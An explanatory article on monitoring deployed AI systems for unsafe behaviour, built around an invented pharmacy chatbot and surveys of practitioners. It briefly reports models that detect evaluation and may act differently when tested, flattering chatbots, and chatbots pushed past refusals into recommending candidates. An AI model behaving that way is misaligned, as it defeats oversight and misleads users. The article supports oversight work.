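# Safety monitoring dashboards for deployed AI systems

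## What is a safety monitoring dashboard?

A safety monitoring dashboard is a live display of how often an AI system behaves unsafely while people are using it. Software behind the display records what the system does, checks the records against safety rules, and alerts the people responsible when unsafe behavior becomes more frequent. A deployed AI system is an AI model in use, together with the software, instructions, data and tools around it. Examples include a customer-service chatbot and an AI agent that edits code on a company's servers. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* that 85% of the practitioners they surveyed agreed that gaps in monitoring are a challenge.

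*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "monitoring" for any measurement of a system that is at least partly in use. This ranges from a yearly field study to a graph that refreshes every minute, and a dashboard is at the fast end of the range.

### A pharmacy chatbot

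Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website, and customers have 100,000 conversations a day with it about opening hours, repeat prescriptions, doses and side effects. Suppose also that it gives an unsafe answer in 1 conversation in 10,000, or 10 a day. For example, a customer who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back, and the chatbot says yes without warning them about bleeding.

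Then the company edits the chatbot's instructions to make its answers shorter. As a side effect, the chatbot leaves out warnings more often, and unsafe conversations rise to 5 in 10,000, or 50 a day. The other 99,950 conversations go as well as before.

Each of those 50 conversations contains a safety breach, which is an output or action of a deployed AI system that breaks a stated safety rule or harms someone. The warfarin answer counts even if the customer never buys the ibuprofen, because it breaks a company rule. The legal term "serious incident" is much narrower. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the EU's AI Act defines it as an incident that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A company that counted only serious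 incidents would record very few breaches before serious harm occurred.

The provider of a chatbot's AI model makes the model and offers it to others. The deployer, here the pharmacy chain, builds the model into a product or uses it in its work. The EU's AI Act also counts as a "provider" a company that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. The pharmacy chain could therefore be both provider and deployer of its chatbot under the Act, while the company that made the underlying model is the provider of the model. In practice, the deployer has the customers, the instructions and the safety rules, and the provider controls the model.

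### Why testing before release cannot settle the matter

The pharmacy chain will have tested its chatbot before release, as it should, but a language model does not always give the same answer to the same question. It writes one small piece of text at a time, scoring many candidates for the next piece and usually picking among the high scorers partly at random. Operators can turn off this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the top candidate. Even then, the answers vary. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that servers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests changes the order in which the machine adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the last digit. When two candidates have almost equal scores, that small difference can change which one is picked, and the rest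 of the answer may then differ too. *GYROval* (2026) cites a demonstration by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical once the company used code whose arithmetic did not depend on how requests were grouped.

A correct answer to the warfarin question in Monday's test shows only that the chatbot got it right once. If the new version gives an unsafe answer in 1 of every 2,000 conversations, and the company tests it on 1,000 conversations like its customers' real ones, there is about a 61% chance (0.9995^1,000) that the test will produce no unsafe answers. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, testers need about 6,000 conversations, and they have to recognise the answer as unsafe. Even that would not show that the edit had made the chatbot worse, because the old version, at 1 in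 10,000, would produce at least one unsafe answer in a test of that size about 45% of the time.

This arithmetic makes the test look better than it is, because it assumes that the testers know what customers will ask, and they mostly don't. Rao and colleagues point out that testing before release happens largely in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real use. A participant in one of their workshops said that the stakes depend on who uses the system, and gave children, elder care and doctors as examples. One developer whom Gao and colleagues interviewed admitted to having dealt with known problems but no unexpected ones. Some recent models can also detect that they are being evaluated, which Rao and colleagues take as a reason to suspect that they behave differently in tests than in use.

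The system also changes after testing. The provider may update the model, and the deployer may edit the instructions or add a new medicine to the database the chatbot uses for facts. Customers' questions change too, from hay fever in May to flu in December. Such changes over time in what a system receives or how it behaves are called drift. According to *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025), monitoring systems seldom track drift or edits to instructions, so errors can go unnoticed until they affect users or break downstream software.

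### How a service can look healthy while its answers are dangerous

AI teams inherited their monitoring vocabulary from software companies. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open project for collecting monitoring data, and its *Signals* defines the basic terms. A log is a recording of an event, such as a customer sending a question at 14:02. A metric is a measurement taken while the system runs, such as the number of questions in the past minute. A trace is the path of one request through the system, which for an AI system means the linked record of every step taken to handle it.

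Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter in the company's handbook on running large services, defines two more terms. A dashboard gives a summary view of a service's core metrics, and may also list recent software changes and the engineer on call. An alert is a notification meant for a human to read, sent as a ticket, an email or a page to someone's phone. Google's teams use alerts so that nobody has to watch a screen for problems, and keep dashboards for people who want to check on the service.

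Google recommends four measurements above all others: latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors (how many requests fail) and saturation (how full the machines are). On the day of the pharmacy's faulty edit, all four look fine even though 50 customers get dangerous advice. Traffic is normal and the machines have room to spare. Latency has probably improved, since shorter answers take less time to write. Errors are at zero because every question gets a reply with the web's standard success code.

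Google's engineers count a response that carries a success code and the wrong content as an error, and they warn that only end-to-end tests can find such cases. Such testing is manageable for a web page with one correct version, but a chatbot's answers have no single correct version, and no test can include the right reply to every question that customers will think of. Imoh (2026), in *What Is AI Observability?*, a guide for developers, calls the result a silent failure, in which the request succeeds but the task fails. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) defines a silent failure as one whose error signal never reaches a human in a form that they can act on, which would include a log full of bad answers that nobody reads.

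Adding a measure of answer quality helps only if the measure can detect the failures that occur. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study by Pandey of seven ways AI agents fail in live use. No standard metric detected more than two of them. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of the system's outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

### Five steps from record to response

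Safety monitoring therefore requires a judgement about what the AI system's answers mean, which ordinary software monitoring does not need. The whole process has five steps.

1. Record. The chatbot's software stores each conversation, along with the version of the model and of the instructions that produced it. (A full trace holds a good deal more.)
2. Judge. A rule, a classifier or a second language model reads the record and decides whether it may show a safety breach. Any of these can serve as the judge, and its decision that a record looks unsafe is a flag. At the pharmacy, the judge might check every answer that names two medicines against a list of dangerous combinations.
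3. Count. Software adds up the flags and divides by the number of conversations. The division matters: if a flu outbreak doubles the traffic to 200,000 conversations, unsafe answers go from 10 to 20 a day although nothing has broken.
4. Alert. When the rate passes a limit that the company has set, a message goes to a named person.
5. Respond. That person finds out whether the problem is real, limits the damage and looks for the cause. At the pharmacy this means restoring the old instructions first, then working out what was wrong with the new ones. With the records to hand, staff can also contact the customers who received bad advice.

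If any step is missing, the others are of little use. A company may store every conversation for years and never judge one of them, or it may do the first four steps well but have no plan for acting on what it finds. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that it is often unclear what should happen after someone detects an anomaly.

The judging step is the weak point because judges make mistakes. Nobody at the pharmacy knows the true numbers of unsafe conversations, 10 and 50 a day. The dashboard shows only the number of flags, which leaves out breaches the judge missed and includes harmless conversations it flagged by mistake.

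A dashboard helps the company learn of faults sooner. The detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and when the responsible team learns of it. The faulty edit adds 40 unsafe conversations a day, so a one-week delay results in 280, most of which the team could have prevented with a same-day warning.

### Filters, tests and monitoring

A filter acts on a single output before the customer reads it. If a classifier finds the chatbot's draft reply unsafe, the customer gets a refusal or a referral to a pharmacist instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though they use extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Monitoring usually comes too late to help that customer, but it can run more slowly, cover the whole conversation, and compare this week with last week. The same classifier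 can do both jobs. Counting the filter's blocks is also useful, because a rise from 30 a day last month to 150 a day now means something upstream has changed. The filter can miss the harm from the faulty edit, since a reply that merely lacks a warning contains no forbidden words. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests using several layers, such as a safety-trained model, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitors.

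A test before release has an advantage over both because it can stop a bad version from reaching anyone. It works best on faults that the team already knows. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of incidents in one deployed AI agent system. The system's thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the new kinds of failure, but they kept 87% of them from happening again. The proportions may well differ in other systems, but the pattern suggests that it is sensible to use monitoring to find new faults and then write tests for them.

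### What else a dashboard can measure

A deployer may want to monitor more than unsafe answers. Rao and colleagues derived six categories of monitoring, each with a guiding question, from three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the invented pharmacy.

| Category | NIST's question | A measurement for the pharmacy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
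| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of checked answers on doses that agree with the company's medicines reference |
| Operations | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Share of questions that get a reply within five seconds |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Share of customers who ask the same thing again in other words |
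| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts per day to obtain another customer's prescription details |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Share of stored conversations deleted by the legal deadline |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Share of chatbot users who stop collecting a long-term medicine, against other customers |

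None of the six categories is called safety, and a safety breach can fall under several of them. The missing ibuprofen warning is a failure of functionality, but if a customer had tricked the chatbot into recommending an overdose, that would appear under security on the same dashboard. Rao and colleagues accept that their categories overlap. They also noticed that practitioners' difficulty with compliance was mainly deciding what to monitor. With functionality, where most of the pharmacy's 50 bad answers belong, practitioners seemed more worried about finding good enough methods and tools than about choosing what to measure.

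## How many teams monitor their AI systems, and what stops the rest?

No one seems to have published a count of the teams that monitor their AI systems for unsafe behavior. The two closest surveys covered monitoring of any kind, and their figures were 77% and 39%. Most of that gap comes from how the researchers worded the question.

### Two surveys that hardly disagree

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people working with machine learning, which covers any software that learns from data, from fraud detectors to language models. Of the respondents, 47% monitored their live systems with automated tools, 19% by hand and 9% through user feedback, while 2% combined these methods. The other 23% did not monitor their systems at all.

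The 77% therefore includes people who wait for users to complain, and without them it falls to 68%. A dashboard with automatic alerts needs automated monitoring, so at most about half of the respondents can have had one.

Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*, report a survey from early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, which 188 practitioners in 25 countries completed. They did not ask whether the respondent monitored anything. They asked what percentage of the machine-learning projects in live use, in the respondent's experience, had models that somebody was actually monitoring. The 160 people who answered were far apart:

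| Share of live projects with monitoring | Respondents who gave this answer |
|---|---|
| Under 20% | 33% |
| 20% to 40% | 21% |
| 40% to 60% | 19% |
| 60% to 80% | 8% |
| 80% to 100% | 19% |

*Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), a companion paper on the same survey, reports that an average of 38.7% of models in live use are monitored. The claim that most such models have no monitoring is based on this figure.

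Both results could be true of the same profession. If 77% of practitioners monitor, and each monitors half of their systems in use, then 38.5% of all systems are monitored, which is almost exactly the 2022 average. The answers in the table also fit the 77% figure fairly well. In the table, 67% of respondents put the share of monitored systems at a fifth or more, so at least that many had seen some monitoring, and some people in the lowest band probably had too.

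The samples differ too. Zimelewicz and colleagues recruited through partner companies and social media, and most of their answers came from Europe and South America, with many more from Brazil than from any other country. About four in five of the respondents to the 2025 survey lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States, and two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer. Naveed and colleagues chose people for their experience with machine learning rather than with monitoring. Even so, people who monitor their systems may be more willing to answer a questionnaire about monitoring than people who don't.

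Neither group of researchers could draw a random sample, because nobody has a list of everyone who builds such systems. Even with a random sample, the 95% interval for 77% of 91 people would run from about 68% to 86%. Zimelewicz and colleagues print much narrower intervals, such as 32.8% to 33.3% for the share of respondents who answered "under 20%". With 160 respondents, the ordinary formula gives roughly 26% to 40%. The printed interval has the width one would expect for uncertainty about the average of the 1,000 resamples the researchers drew from their own data, rather than uncertainty about practitioners in general.

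All of these answers are also self-reported. None of the researchers inspected the systems, and respondents may have wanted to look diligent or may not have known what monitoring a colleague in operations had switched on.

### What they monitor

If the pharmacy chain's engineers only graphed the chatbot's response times, they could truthfully tell a researcher that they monitor it, but the graph would not show the faulty edit.

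Much real-world monitoring seems to be of this kind. Naveed and colleagues sorted what their respondents monitor into eight categories: model performance, data quality and drift, response time, use of computing resources, system reliability, security and privacy, fairness, and cost. Respondents mainly monitored performance, response time, computing resources and drift, and monitored fairness, privacy and cost far less often. There is no separate category for harmful advice, so the missing ibuprofen warning would have to show up under model performance. Teams measure performance with statistics such as accuracy, which they can calculate only if somebody already knows the right answer.

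Practitioners do care about safety. When Naveed and colleagues asked which aspects of monitoring respondents prioritized, safety got 9% of the choices, behind only model performance (12%) and response time (11%). The researchers noticed a similar gap between concern and practice for fairness, and suggested that the extra work of setting up and running such monitors may be one reason.

In the 2022 survey, 63% of the respondents who answered said that teams monitored the inputs and outputs of their models, and 13% said that they monitored fairness. Safety monitoring requires reading inputs and outputs, but a team can monitor them only for changes in length, format or topic, without checking whether any answer was dangerous.

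The 2025 survey suggests that teams without monitoring may have faults they do not know about. About three in four respondents who monitored their systems had encountered faults in live use, compared with about half of those who did not. If both groups' systems fail about equally often, some faults went unnoticed in the group without monitoring. But some teams may have started monitoring because of a bad failure, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

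Naveed and colleagues also asked how long it took to identify and fix a fault:

| Time to find and fix a fault | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than a day | 16% |
| 1 to 2 days | 44% |
| 3 to 5 days | 23% |
| One week | 4% |
| More than a week | 12% |

At the pharmacy, a team that needed two days would let through 80 extra unsafe conversations, and a team that needed five days would let through 200. A fault like that one would probably take longer to find and fix, because respondents could only report faults they had eventually found, and many of those they described were slow responses or overloaded servers, which are hard to miss. The question also combined the time to notice a fault with the time to repair it, so nobody can work out the detection delay from the answers.

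### Teams that run language models and agents

Surveys of machine learning in general group chatbots with older systems, such as sales forecasting models. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a survey of newer systems. It covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a company database. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had an agent in live or pilot use.

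They asked how teams check what their agents produce, but not how many teams monitor for safety. Of the 31 people who answered, 74% relied on humans, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used rules, and many combined methods. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers). Those 15 teams compared versions on real users, collected feedback and monitored the agent in live use.

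For many of these agents, human checking is a workable substitute for a dashboard. Just over half served the company's own employees, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. An engineer who reads each of an agent's suggestions before acting on it checks every output. To save effort, some teams had a judge model score its confidence in each response, and experts then read the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest.

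The pharmacy chain could use the same sampling, but its staff could not read everything. At one minute per conversation, reading 100,000 conversations would take more than 200 people a full eight-hour day. The chatbot's answers also reach customers without anyone checking them first. The people Pan and colleagues interviewed knew this difference well, and many had released their agents to coworkers first because mistakes would do less damage.

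Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The figures come from a small group drawn partly from the researchers' own networks, and agents have changed a lot since 2025. Pan's team says it is now auditing deployed systems directly, which would avoid relying on self-reports.

The other recent evidence is about evaluation in general. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products built on language models, cites earlier work on teams at Microsoft. Those teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms, and 46.5% chose their metrics ad hoc. A team without a settled way to tell good answers from bad ones has little to put on a safety dashboard, however good its software.

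### What developers complain about

In a study first posted in March 2025 and since revised, Gao and colleagues examined how developers who build on other people's models deal with AI failures. They conducted hour-long interviews, 16 of which were usable. Eleven of these interviewees came from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and five from the researchers' own contacts. The researchers used the interviewees' answers to write a questionnaire for 86 practitioners, then compared the developers' worries with 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms.

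One interviewee, a developer of language software at a large organisation, wanted a dashboard that would detect failures as they occurred, so that the team would not have to rely on user feedback. Only one other interviewee raised the lack of monitoring systems, but when asked about it in a survey, 85% of the 86 respondents agreed that it was a challenge.

That is a big jump from 2 in 16. It is easier to agree with a problem on a list than to think of it unprompted, and these respondents agreed with almost everything on the list:

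| Difficulty | Respondents who agreed |
|---|---|
| Models are hard to interpret | 87% |
| Developers lack technical knowledge | 86% |
| Benchmarks and evaluation measures are lacking | 85% |
| Systems for monitoring deployed software are lacking | 85% |
| Methods are unreliable | 84% |
| Models are hard to monitor and maintain | 83% |
| There are too few staff | 83% |
| Policies are hard to interpret | 79% |
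| There is too little money or time | 74% |
| Preventing failures reduces performance | 64% |

The 85% figure shows that developers recognise the problem, but not that monitoring bothers them more than other things. More respondents agreed that a lack of staff and knowledge was an obstacle than agreed that a lack of money was, which suggests that many would still struggle to monitor their systems even with a free tool.

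The 86 respondents came from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers recruited 130 people and removed 44, mostly because they lacked experience or their descriptions of their own projects were not believable. The researchers were right to check, but having to remove a third of the sample leaves some doubt about the remaining respondents.

Gao and colleagues' survey also doesn't show how many developers monitor their models, because the questionnaire covered only practices that at least half of the 16 interviewees had mentioned. Seven interviewees, one too few, said that they monitored their models' inputs and outputs. One of them got a notification of every prompt, along with the model's output.

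The interviews show more clearly why monitoring is hard. A developer of a customer-service system said customers' questions and problems kept changing, so the information behind the system needed constant updating. Developers also lacked a threshold for when a change in behavior was large enough to act on, and they had trouble reproducing failures users had seen. One said the field had no agreed best practice for monitoring, and another had no safety specialist on the team.

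Developers may also look for the wrong things. Careless or unintended use of AI software, including too much trust in its answers, featured in 31% of the 874 incidents. Only six interviewees raised it, and survey respondents rated it the least important of eight concerns, though still 4.21 out of 5. A dashboard built around developers' worries might not track customers who use a chatbot in place of a doctor.

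### What makes monitoring hard for those who do it

Naveed and colleagues asked an open question about the obstacles to monitoring. About a third of their sample answered, or some 31 people. The researchers grouped the answers under four headings:

- **Overhead (40%).** Monitoring takes staff time and computing resources. People have to learn the tools, adapt them and deal with false alarms.
- **Set-up (31%).** Somebody has to choose what to measure and at what level to send an alert.
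- **Integration (21%).** The monitoring tool has to receive data from a system whose designers may never have planned for it.
- **Data (8%).** Trusted right answers are missing, or privacy rules restrict what a team can record.

The survey had so few respondents that the exact percentages mean little. A more serious limit is that the researchers asked only people who already monitored their systems what the obstacles were, so the answers come from people who had overcome them. The survey did not collect the reasons of the 23% who do not monitor, which matter most here. These people may have met the same obstacles and given up, or they may never have tried, perhaps because nobody asked them to or because they thought their system harmless.

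Still, the complaints are plausible reasons for not starting to monitor. One respondent, who worked on systems that look up documents before answering, said that generic monitors were not feasible because the answers vary so much from field to field. Another could not find ready-made tools for small systems. Several respondents monitored generative AI by hand because they could not find a suitable automated tool.

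Earlier interview studies summarised by Naveed and colleagues had similar findings. Shergadwala and colleagues (2022) talked to 13 practitioners, who wanted meaningful alerts and monitors they could adapt to their own field. They distrusted the available methods for detecting drift and worried about showing private data to outside monitoring companies. Shankar and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers, who described running models in live use as manual, repetitive teamwork. The engineers found rare errors, which would include the pharmacy's fault, especially hard to track down.

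Lewis and colleagues (2021) interviewed 20 practitioners about mismatches between the people who build a model and the people who run it. In live systems, the most prominent mismatch was a lack of the measurements, logs and user feedback needed to notice and correct errors. Safety engineers were also unsure how to monitor their systems. Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people about safety-critical systems, and they complained that runtime checks were unclear and that safety standards gave no technical guidance on monitoring machine learning.

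These studies are small, but the same few difficulties came up with different people and different questions over several years, which is better evidence than any one of the percentages.

### What NIST heard

Rao and colleagues consulted a wider range of people. In April and May 2025, NIST held three workshops, one for 33 federal agency staff, one for 26 invited experts from outside government, and one for 157 participants in its AI Consortium. NIST staff took notes but did not record the sessions, so the quotations in the report are near-verbatim. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements and excerpts from the 87 papers by theme.

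This method is good for identifying kinds of difficulty, but it cannot show how common they are. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors of AI systems (people could choose more than one role). The report gives no figure for how many organisations monitor their AI systems.

Participants' most general complaint was that nobody has agreed on how to monitor AI systems. There are no trusted standards, and buyers have little help choosing among products. One participant asked whether commercial monitoring tools existed, and then asked, "Has anyone assessed them?"

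This is partly because the right measurements depend on how the system is used. The pharmacy needs to know how often its chatbot approves dangerous combinations of medicines. A bank would want to know how often its chatbot misstates the terms of a loan, and hardly any of the pharmacy's rules would help it. One participant said that such differences kept their organisation from building simple monitoring features into a platform that everyone could use.

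Many teams also lack a baseline, meaning a record of how the system behaved when it was working normally. If the pharmacy chain had never measured its rate of 1 unsafe conversation in 10,000, it could learn nothing about the edit from a reading of 5 in 10,000. To get a baseline it needs ground truth, which here means a sample of conversations in which a pharmacist has marked the unsafe ones. Participants said that good ground truth was scarce, and according to one of the papers in NIST's review, it is often late, expensive or unavailable after deployment.

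Participants also described struggling to keep up with vendors' releases and to make sure they could monitor each new feature before switching it on. A baseline from March may be useless by June if the provider has replaced the model.

All of this takes people who understand both AI and the field in question, and participants found them hard to hire and train. One warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". The shortage makes the other problems worse, since it takes an expert to choose the measures, mark the sample and decide whether a new model needs a new baseline.

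Some organisations cannot see what they would have to monitor. Employees may use AI services through personal accounts, and deployers often know little about the data and inner workings of a provider's model. Participants disagreed about who should do the monitoring, or had not yet decided. They also mentioned privacy limits, scattered logs, cost and weak incentives.

### A missing tool, or a tool that nobody has set up for safety

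Gao and colleagues found that 85% of developers agree that monitoring systems are lacking, but did not ask whether no product can do what they need or their company has a monitoring product and uses it only to graph response times. In the first case, somebody has to invent a product. In the second, somebody has to write safety rules and connect them to the existing one.

In 2022, having to develop their own tools was among the monitoring problems that respondents to a survey by Zimelewicz and colleagues reported most often, along with choosing metrics and a lack of experience. Many products are now available. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic papers, company web pages and other sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. For safety, the sources describe trained classifiers, rules, language models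 as judges, human review and filters that block bad outputs.

The same review indicates that monitoring products run checks and send alerts largely by themselves, but customers still do most of the work of choosing the measures, deciding what normal looks like, and finding out why an alert went off. This fits the 2025 survey, in which set-up and integration together made up half of the obstacles, and the improvement respondents most often requested was automatic set-up of monitors.

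The dashboard is probably the easy part for the pharmacy chain, which can buy one or add a graph of flags to the software that already graphs its response times. A vendor might supply a general list of drug interactions to start from, but it can't tell the chain which of its answers need a warning about bleeding. A pharmacist has to decide what counts as unsafe, and an engineer has to turn that decision into a check that runs on every conversation.

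Some teams still lack a tool, especially small ones and those in specialised fields. A company that finds a suitable product has little reason to trust it yet. A year and a half after the participant asked NIST whether anyone had assessed the products, the review found limited evidence that anyone had. Of the 78 sources in the review that presented an approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine reported an evaluation in live use. Most of the 45 were the websites of companies that sell monitoring tools.

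### Those who rely on users

Teams without automated monitoring can still learn of faults from their users, and 9% of respondents to the 2025 survey said they monitored this way. But when Gao and colleagues asked developers how often they used each of eight practices against AI failures, collecting user feedback about failures came last. It averaged 2.86 on a scale from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task"), and 12.8% of respondents never did it. Checking the quality of training data came first, with an average of 3.25.

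An average of 2.86 shows that developers pay some attention to feedback, and the gap between first and last is small. The researchers explain the low score by saying that developers often see feedback as somebody else's job. That may be true in a large company, where a support team may be reading the complaints. Open-source developers usually have no support team, and several of those interviewed released their software "as is" and rarely checked what users said about it afterward.

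## What do user complaints catch, and what do they miss?

A team that waits for customers to complain will learn little about rare faults, as a rough calculation shows.

### From a bad answer to a complaint

If the chatbot tells the pharmacy customer on warfarin that ibuprofen is fine, its team will learn of the mistake from her only if she notices some harm, and many customers in her position would have no symptoms or only a few bruises. She then has to blame the chatbot's answer rather than the warfarin or her age, and think it worth complaining about. Her complaint also has to get past the local branch or the general helpdesk to the people who run the chatbot. Even people in the field can be unsure where to send a report. At a NIST workshop, one participant asked where to report a model's behavior as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

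Some cases are lost at each step between an unsafe answer and a report, and the losses multiply. Suppose that 1 in 5 customers who get an unsafe answer notice a problem, half of those blame the chatbot, 1 in 5 of those complain, and half of the complaints reach the right team. That team would then hear about only 1% of the cases (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). These figures are invented, but none is especially pessimistic.

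The number of complaints to expect is

complaints a day = conversations a day × base rate × share reported

where the base rate is the share of all conversations that contain a safety breach. Before the faulty edit, the pharmacy has 100,000 × 1/10,000 × 1% = 0.1 complaints a day about unsafe answers, or one in ten days. After the edit it has 100,000 × 5/10,000 × 1% = 0.5, or one in two days.

Finally, the complaints about the problem have to stand out from the rest. Suppose the team also gets 200 complaints a day about late deliveries, forgotten passwords and the chatbot's tone. Chance alone moves a daily total of that size up or down by about 14, so nobody will notice an extra 0.4 complaints a day. If the team watched only the total and counted a rise as real once it was twice the usual random variation, it would need about 5,000 days of complaints, or more than 13 years. This assumes that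 nothing else about the complaints changes.

### The sum with measured rates

The 1% is an assumption, and the nearest real figures come from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in AI products. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used an internal coding assistant at Google for nine weeks. They pressed one of the buttons in about 120 of roughly 6,300 conversations, or 2%, and rated 0.6% of single exchanges. The paper attributes the low rates to people having little motivation to interrupt their work.

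Members of the public trying out a new, experimental chatbot pressed the feedback buttons far more often. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) covers more than 227,000 conversations with BlenderBot 3, which Meta opened to the public in 2022. Users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down at least once in 19% of them.

If the pharmacy's customers reported unsafe answers at these rates, the team would receive:

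| Share reported | Before the edit (10 breaches a day) | After the edit (50 breaches a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (Google's developers, per exchange) | One report in 17 days | One in 3 days |
| 1% (assumed) | One in 10 days | One in 2 days |
| 2% (Google's developers, per conversation) | One in 5 days | 1 a day |
| 19% (BlenderBot 3, per conversation) | 2 a day | 9 or 10 a day |

The bottom row looks much better, but a button that people press often also collects more reports about other problems. BlenderBot 3's users gave a thumbs down to 2.2% of its messages, mostly for being nonsensical or off topic. They marked only 0.1% as inappropriate. If the pharmacy's chatbot sends three replies per conversation and customers dislike 2.2% of them, the team gets 6,600 thumbs down a day. An increase of seven or eight a day would take over a year to detect in the total.

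These rates include praise and measure the share of all conversations that users rated, but the formula uses the share of unsafe answers that users reported. That share could be higher, since angry users have more reason to report an answer, or much lower, since many people who get an unsafe answer don't realize it's unsafe. To measure it, someone would first have to find the unsafe answers without relying on user reports.

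Users' ratings are also sometimes wrong. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), paid reviewers who looked at the same messages agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes.

Surveying every user does not solve the problem. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who expected pop-up surveys to be ignored or to "only be responded to by people who are unhappy". This is one person's experience, and nobody at the workshop measured it. If the participant is right, such surveys would be fairly good at finding rude or useless answers but would probably miss the warfarin answer, because that customer got a quick, friendly yes.

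### Breaches that users seldom report

People ask a chatbot for a voter-registration deadline because they don't know it, so they are badly placed to notice a wrong one. On the eve of the US midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a consulting firm working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

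Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four, and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because the testers did part of the testing through its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared the two routes and found the answers similar.

In one case, Claude gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who believed them had no reason to complain until the real deadline had passed, and might then have blamed the election office.

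Omissions are harder still to notice. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found that 29% of answers to its general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of these were accurate but left out something a voter would need, such as a deadline or a way to prove identity. Two answers from Meta's model Muse Spark put Election Day on November 4, a day late. Plenty of voters would notice that mistake, but few would notice a missing deadline, because nothing in the answer is false. The pharmacy's missing bleeding warning is the same kind of error.

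Users also don't report breaches they asked for. NPR tested five chatbots by posing as voters in New York. All five at first declined to recommend candidates, but after two or three prompts, often including a claim to be in a hurry, four produced lists of candidates to consider. If a company has a rule against recommending candidates, such a list is a breach, but the user who wanted it won't report it. A customer who has talked the pharmacy's chatbot into explaining how to get more of an opioid than the doctor prescribed won't report that either.

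Anthropic told NPR that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude during one week in September. That figure counts requests, and Claude may have answered most of them properly. But the requests were as rare as the pharmacy's unsafe answers before the edit, about 1 in 10,000, and Anthropic could calculate the rate because it had sampled the conversations themselves.

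People also like flattery, so complaints can miss it. If a chatbot tells a customer that their plan to stop taking blood-pressure tablets is brave and well informed, the customer may well press the thumbs up. ChatGPT's users did complain about flattery in April 2025, but that flattery was crude and obvious to nearly everyone.

User complaints can miss harm to people who never used the system. For example, a woman might ask a pharmacy's chatbot about doses for her father, who takes the tablets without knowing where the advice came from. Similarly, if a doctor uses an AI scribe (software that writes up appointment notes) and it records the wrong dose, the hospital patient may never see the note.

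Some harm does not show in any single case. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, give the hypothetical example of a bank's loan software that refuses financially healthy Black applicants more often than others. Each refusal could have an innocent explanation, and only a comparison of many applications would reveal the pattern.

### Signals that users give without complaining

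Few users click thumbs up or thumbs down, but many react to a bad answer in their next message by rephrasing the request, pointing out the mistake or swearing. Nam and colleagues had a language model score the sentiment of each follow-up message to Google's coding assistant on a five-point scale, from extremely negative to extremely positive. About 8% of all messages expressed positive or negative sentiment, more than 13 times the share that received a thumbs rating, and most of these were negative. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and the model's scores matched their labels 75% of the time overall and 85% of the time for negative messages.

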